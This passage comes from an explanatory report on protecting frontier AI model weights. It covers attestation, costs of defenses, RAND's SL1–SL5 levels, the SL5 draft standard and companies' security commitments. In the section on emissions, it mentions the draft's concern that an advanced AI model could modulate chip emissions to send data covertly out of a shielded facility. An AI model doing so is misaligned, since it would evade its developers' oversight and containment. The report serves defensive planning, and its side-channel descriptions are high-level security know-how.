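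- The other method, from Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, links the attestation report to a separate security chip that the cloud provider has certified. It can also check the host's software, but is harder to install.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains its own database of approved hardware. So far, it relies on human witnesses to verify that a particular provider controls a particular machine. This could be slow at a large site. A 100-megawatt site has about 20,000 host processors. If each check took five minutes, which is an assumption rather than a measured figure, one person would need about 42 working weeks to check them all.

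*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine is running in its cloud, but that Google had no equivalent for its ordinary confidential virtual machines. Someone could therefore run Google's published firmware at home and get an attestation that looked the same as one from Google's cloud.

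All these lists require the customer to trust the operator again. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider won't attack its own machines because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This is a reasonable argument about a large company's commercial interests, but it applies less well to a dishonest employee or a secret government order. A dishonest operator could also remove an approved machine from the building. According to Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, the machine would keep passing the check until its approval expired or the operator updated the list.

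The lists are still useful because they stop a stranger from posing as a trusted data center with a forged report, and because customers can check them to see whom they are trusting.

### Costs compared

| Defense | Leak or attack addressed | Cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU confidential computing | Host software reading weights or prompts | 0–17% of output in most inference tests, up to 39% with unsuitable software; 11–24% longer training steps | Good for single machines, though vendors ran many of the tests; weak for clusters |
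| Restricted sensors | Spying through power readings, timers and counters | Less monitoring; poor tuning until software adapts | Measured effects, but no separate figure for the slowdown |
| Separate GPUs for each customer | Leaks between customers | Idle GPUs; almost nothing for a developer with whole racks | Tested on one B300 machine; cost calculated from group sizes |
| ECC | Isolated bit flips | About 6% of memory on some cards, plus some speed | Estimate from the apparent design |
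| Masking | Probe attacks on weights | At least half the speed of masked layers | Estimate from the arithmetic |
| Shuffling | Probe attacks on weights | Depends on how finely the chip shuffles | No figure; only the benefit is estimated |
| Dummy workloads | Power patterns visible from outside | About 26% more power in quiet periods in one example | Estimate from measured power |
| Traffic padding | Topics and text inferred from packets | Tens of kilobytes per reply; short delays if tokens are grouped | Estimate from an invented example |
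| Shielding | Antennas outside the shield | Construction, filters and harder maintenance | No price; benefit calculated for an invented shield |
| Tamper-detecting enclosures | Interposers and other added hardware | Harder cooling and repairs; false alarms | Estimate only |
| Memory freshness | Replay of old data by an interposer | About 14% more memory, extra reads and new processors | Memory calculated for one design; speed unmeasured at this scale |
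| Location checks | Chips moved to another region | Trusted servers and firmware changes | Sound physical principle; no cost figure |
| Lists of approved machines | Forged attestation from unknown machines | Inspections and record keeping; renewed trust in the operator | Working designs; little evidence at scale |

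## Expert threat assessments and security standards

Whether a shielded room or a redesigned chip is worth its cost depends partly on who is likely to attack. Laboratory experiments can't measure that, so companies and governments rely on the judgment of security specialists. Some of these specialists know about classified operations or undisclosed incidents that published research doesn't cover, but outsiders can't check this information.

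### How RAND collected its estimates

Much of the later work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND. RAND researchers interviewed 32 people about how someone might steal a frontier model's weights. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six security industry experts, four independent AI experts and two insider threat specialists.

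*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 methods of attack and rates how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Any step that directly helps the thief, such as stealing a key, counts as a success, so a high score for side channels would not mean that someone could copy a whole model that way.

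The scores are rough summaries of opinion, not calculated averages, and most interviewees commented on fewer than half of the methods. None of the groups was made up of specialists in hardware side channels, though some individuals may have had that background. Side channels were among the methods the experts disagreed about most. They also disagreed more about states than about amateurs and criminals.

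RAND looked for a real case of each attack method and published what it found, so outsiders can check some of the evidence. In one side-channel case, the CIA used microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy to pick up signals from a cipher machine. In another, researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. Neither case involved an AI accelerator.

According to RAND, many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because the weights are so large and the channel is so slow. RAND adds that an attacker could still use a side channel to steal a key that unlocks the weights. Published experiments are consistent with both points. Probes have recovered only small parts of the weights of a model running on a GPU, while the TEE.fail team stole an entire attestation key.

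For a few attack methods that only some states use, RAND's researchers accepted the word of several experts that unpublished cases existed. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The NSA's interception of shipments became public only through a leak, which makes these claims plausible, but outsiders cannot verify them.

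### Five security levels

RAND used the estimates to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical access | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Cloud providers' data centers | No specific measure |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, authorized entry and visitor logs | No specific measure |
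| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Guards or locks at all times; searches for intruders and hidden devices | No specific measure |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | No phones or other devices near the weights; a record of every entry | Protection against the simplest attacks |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections | Advanced measures, such as added noise and time delays |

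SL4 protects against emissions through simple precautions, such as keeping the machines away from windows, untrusted devices and thin shared walls. A developer renting cloud space would need at least a separate room for its hardware. Only SL5 includes the protection used for top-secret intelligence.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, when available, with protection against physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs didn't offer this. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD still exclude such attacks from their threat models, so a developer can't fully meet this condition with the products researchers have examined.

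Another SL4 measure uses hardware such as low-bandwidth cables to limit how much data can leave the protected machines. The suggested limit is a small share of the weights' size per year, for example 5%. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, so copying the whole model would take 20 years. However, a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes and would take about a fiftieth of a second to send. Limiting cable bandwidth also doesn't stop data from leaking through radio emissions, which become relatively more important once a developer has blocked the easier ways to take data out.

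The interviewees disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

In a later report, RAND extended its security levels to algorithmic insights (the technical ideas behind a model) and listed 44 ways to steal them. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organization. A model's architecture is also hard to protect because it takes up little space, many employees need to know it, and ModelSpy could recover much of it from a radio signal.

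### The SL5 draft and its assumed attacker

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the highest level into requirements for builders and buyers in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They published the first version, dated March 2026, as a preprint in May. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025 that wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

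The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public research. They can spend years on one operation, using access that a state has built up over decades. Their budget is up to $1 billion, so the price of attack equipment would not stop them.

The draft is mainly for a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own. These systems would create most of their value inside the company, so the company could disconnect them from the internet. RAND's 2024 security levels, by contrast, had to allow for models that serve the public online. Disconnection would stop eavesdroppers from studying a chatbot's packets and customers from timing a shared cache. Risks would remain from staff, suppliers, emissions and the encrypted links between the company's own sites.

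Within this isolated network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", separate areas that run only approved and signed code. Each enclave must fit inside one facility and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training a model across several sites, an issue Thiergart and colleagues list among their open questions.

### How the draft extends existing rules

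The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the original controls, fills in details they leave open and adds guidance. For example, one control requires an organization to authenticate certain devices before they connect, but lets the organization choose which ones. For this control, Thiergart and colleagues specify the accelerators in Weight Enclaves and add that these must authenticate one another without relying on the host.

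The first version covers only measures with long lead times. A complete version would build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline, and add most of the controls that high-security organizations already use.

For buildings, the draft borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 705, a 2010 US directive governing SCIFs, the secure rooms where officials handle sensitive intelligence. Any system with network access to protected information must be in a "Red Zone" enclosed by continuous walls, floor and ceiling. Windows are prohibited unless safety codes require them, and everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and a visiting technician needs a constant escort. These rules would make it much harder for a lone technician to attach an interposer during a repair, although two insiders could still do it together.

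Some rules are stricter than those for an ordinary SCIF. Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone must run through a physically protected line even when it is encrypted, whereas the usual rule requires this only for unencrypted traffic.

The draft is weaker than the SCIF standard on accreditation, because it lets the company's own security chief approve the facility, whereas a SCIF needs government accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

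### Emissions

The draft applies the US government's TEMPEST rules to Red Zones. The builder has to shield the zone against radio signals and condition its power supply so that nobody can learn about the computations from the power line. Wireless devices are banned.

In Weight Enclaves, racks that process protected models also need their own shielding, which must reduce signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. An attacker outside the rack would then need ten billion times as many traces, assuming that the noise stays the same and the shield achieves the full reduction even around its doors, pipes and cables. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels, and they give no price.

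Their second reason for shielding is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary a chip's emissions to send messages out. They cite no demonstration of this by an AI model, but the physical mechanism is real. RAND lists experiments in which malicious software on isolated computers used memory circuits or storage cables as radio transmitters.

### Accelerators and suppliers

Current confidential computing on GPUs depends on the host, which the TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior attacks compromised. The draft calls for an accelerator that protects itself even if an attacker controls the host. The chip would control which parts of its memory the host can read, hold its own keys, encrypt its links to other chips and reject unsigned code. It would also need tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including in its arithmetic circuits and memory.

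Thiergart and colleagues say current products fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the host processor. Current chips also can't stop a composition attack, in which a malicious host combines several approved operations to extract data. Ascend-CC, a research design, doesn't require trusting the host processor and checks the order of operations. Developers could also merge operations into larger programs and verify that those don't leak data, which would be more work for them but wouldn't require the chipmaker's help.

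None of the features on this list would reduce the chip's own emissions. The draft relies on shielding to contain them, so a probe inside the rack would pick up the same signals as before, and the defense against such a probe would depend on escorts and inspections.

The draft's guidance on suppliers mostly refers to NIST's existing guidance, SP 800-161. Buyers would keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and inspect critical parts by methods such as X-ray imaging and electrical testing. They would also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the security features work. Testing a sample could reveal a flaw shared by every chip, but would probably miss tampering if only a few chips were altered. Chipmakers would need protection against tampering during design and manufacture, since a backdoor added at either stage could bypass every other defense.

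### What private companies can't do alone

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that industry may not be able to meet some of the requirements. They doubt that private background checks are good enough against the assumed attacker. They also don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, or whether even two encryption devices in series can secure a long-distance link against a state. Some of the best tools, including NSA-certified encryption devices and a program of trusted chip factories, are available only to the government and its contractors.

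*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government can provide everything SL5 needs, such as help from counterintelligence agencies, and that market incentives won't lead companies to pay for protection at this level. The second claim is plausible because a theft could harm people outside the company.

RAND's report and the SL5 draft overlap too much to count as two independent opinions. The draft takes its definition of SL5 from RAND, and the acknowledgments in both list the security specialists Jason Clinton (Anthropic), Vijay Bolina (formerly Google DeepMind) and Phil Venables (formerly Google Cloud). The draft notes that the people it thanks don't necessarily endorse all of it.

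### Gaps in other guidance

NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centers with the supercomputers that scientists use. NIST released the draft on July 27 and accepted comments until September 25. The draft leaves the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort.

Guo and Tomlinson barely discuss emissions. They mention side channels briefly, mainly as a risk between customers who share hardware, and cite Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. They also say confidential computing isolates data even from a data center's operators. That overstates the protection, because an operator with an interposer can bypass it on the Intel and AMD servers that researchers have tested.

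The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines how well widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, suit a data center that trains frontier models for one owner. It finds that they rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified settings. Like the SL5 Task Force, the foundation recommends adding overlays to existing standards, but its other immediate recommendations concern stored copies of models, management networks and incident response rather than emissions.

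The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gives side channels more weight. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists them as one of three neglected kinds of attack, along with hardware supply-chain attacks and the theft of weights. Grunewald and Gershovich, who drew on 21 experts, think today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended, and note that secret chip designs make this hard for independent researchers to check. They want governments to fund research on chips that leak less, which the SL5 draft doesn't require. They base their argument on how neglected these attacks are and what states could do, not on evidence that anyone has attacked a data center this way.

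More standards are on the way. The program of a workshop held by NIST (2026) on July 22 and 23 lists talks on three of them:

- An SL3 standard from RAND. A brief search found no published text. If it follows the 2024 levels, it will cover guards and searches but not emissions.
- A framework for AI data center security from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. In their draft a few days later, Guo and Tomlinson still described the framework for the whole data center as an "ongoing effort".
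- AI705, an overlay on Directive 705 from the SL5 Task Force, which covers secure work areas and protection against emissions.

### What AI companies have committed to

Companies' security commitments depend on which attackers they plan for. Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 Security Standard to stop criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out state programs that target the company specifically because it expected testing to confirm that the models concerned would add little to those attackers' ability to do harm. In an early version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind set the first level above normal industry practice at roughly RAND's SL3.

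Both commitments fall below the level at which RAND first calls for protection against emissions. A company could meet them in full without defending against an attacker who uses an antenna or a power meter. A company may do more than it promised, and security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft does not bind either company.

On physical tampering, Apple's account of its server inspections is unusually specific.

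### Should work on physical leakage wait?

One view is that software security should come before defenses against side channels, because attackers have easier options. Someone who breaks into an employee's account or bribes an engineer may be able to copy the weights directly, without a probe or millions of traces. The RAND interviewees broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk but were divided over side channels. Of more than 20,000 US data breaches that RAND cites, almost 12% involved a physical element. That supports starting with software, but the figure covers only detected and reported breaches, so it is weak evidence about secret state operations.

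The interviewees who considered SL3 sufficient come closest to this view, though RAND doesn't identify them. RAND's advice partly supports their position. It recommends putting mature versions of one level's measures in place before spending heavily on the next, except for measures that take years, which a developer in a hurry should start in parallel. RAND also warns that strong software security doesn't make up for weak physical security, since attackers can choose which one to target.

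Thiergart and colleagues disagree and argue that preparation has to start now. A chipmaker has to include security features before it sends a design to the factory, and a builder can't easily add a continuous shield to a finished data center. IAPS likewise argues that it is simpler and cheaper to include security from the start. Sella Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national program in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that would include hardware and facilities. The program is meant to give the US the option of SL5 if it becomes necessary.

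The disagreement is partly about probability. Suppose a protection costs *E* if the developer includes it from the start and *L* if the developer adds it later, and the chance of needing it is *p*. Building it early is cheaper on average if

*E* < *p* × *L*

If shielding cost $10 million during construction and $40 million afterward, both invented figures, installing it during construction would have the lower expected cost when the chance of needing it was above 25%. Any theft during the delay would strengthen the case for installing it early, while a better or cheaper design that arrived in the meantime would weaken it.

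For chips, *L* can be very high because the developer would have to replace the hardware, whereas an operator can add traffic padding and restrictions on power sensors to a running system. The argument for starting early is therefore strongest for accelerators and buildings. It doesn't require a developer to spend less on software security or insider threats today.

A smaller facility might avoid some of the dispute. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a design meant to resist a state attacker, with fixed software, no network connection, restricted deliveries and as few people on site as possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that such facilities could be built today with proven technology. They would suit national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, but a company that constantly changes its software and serves millions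 of users couldn't work under those limits.
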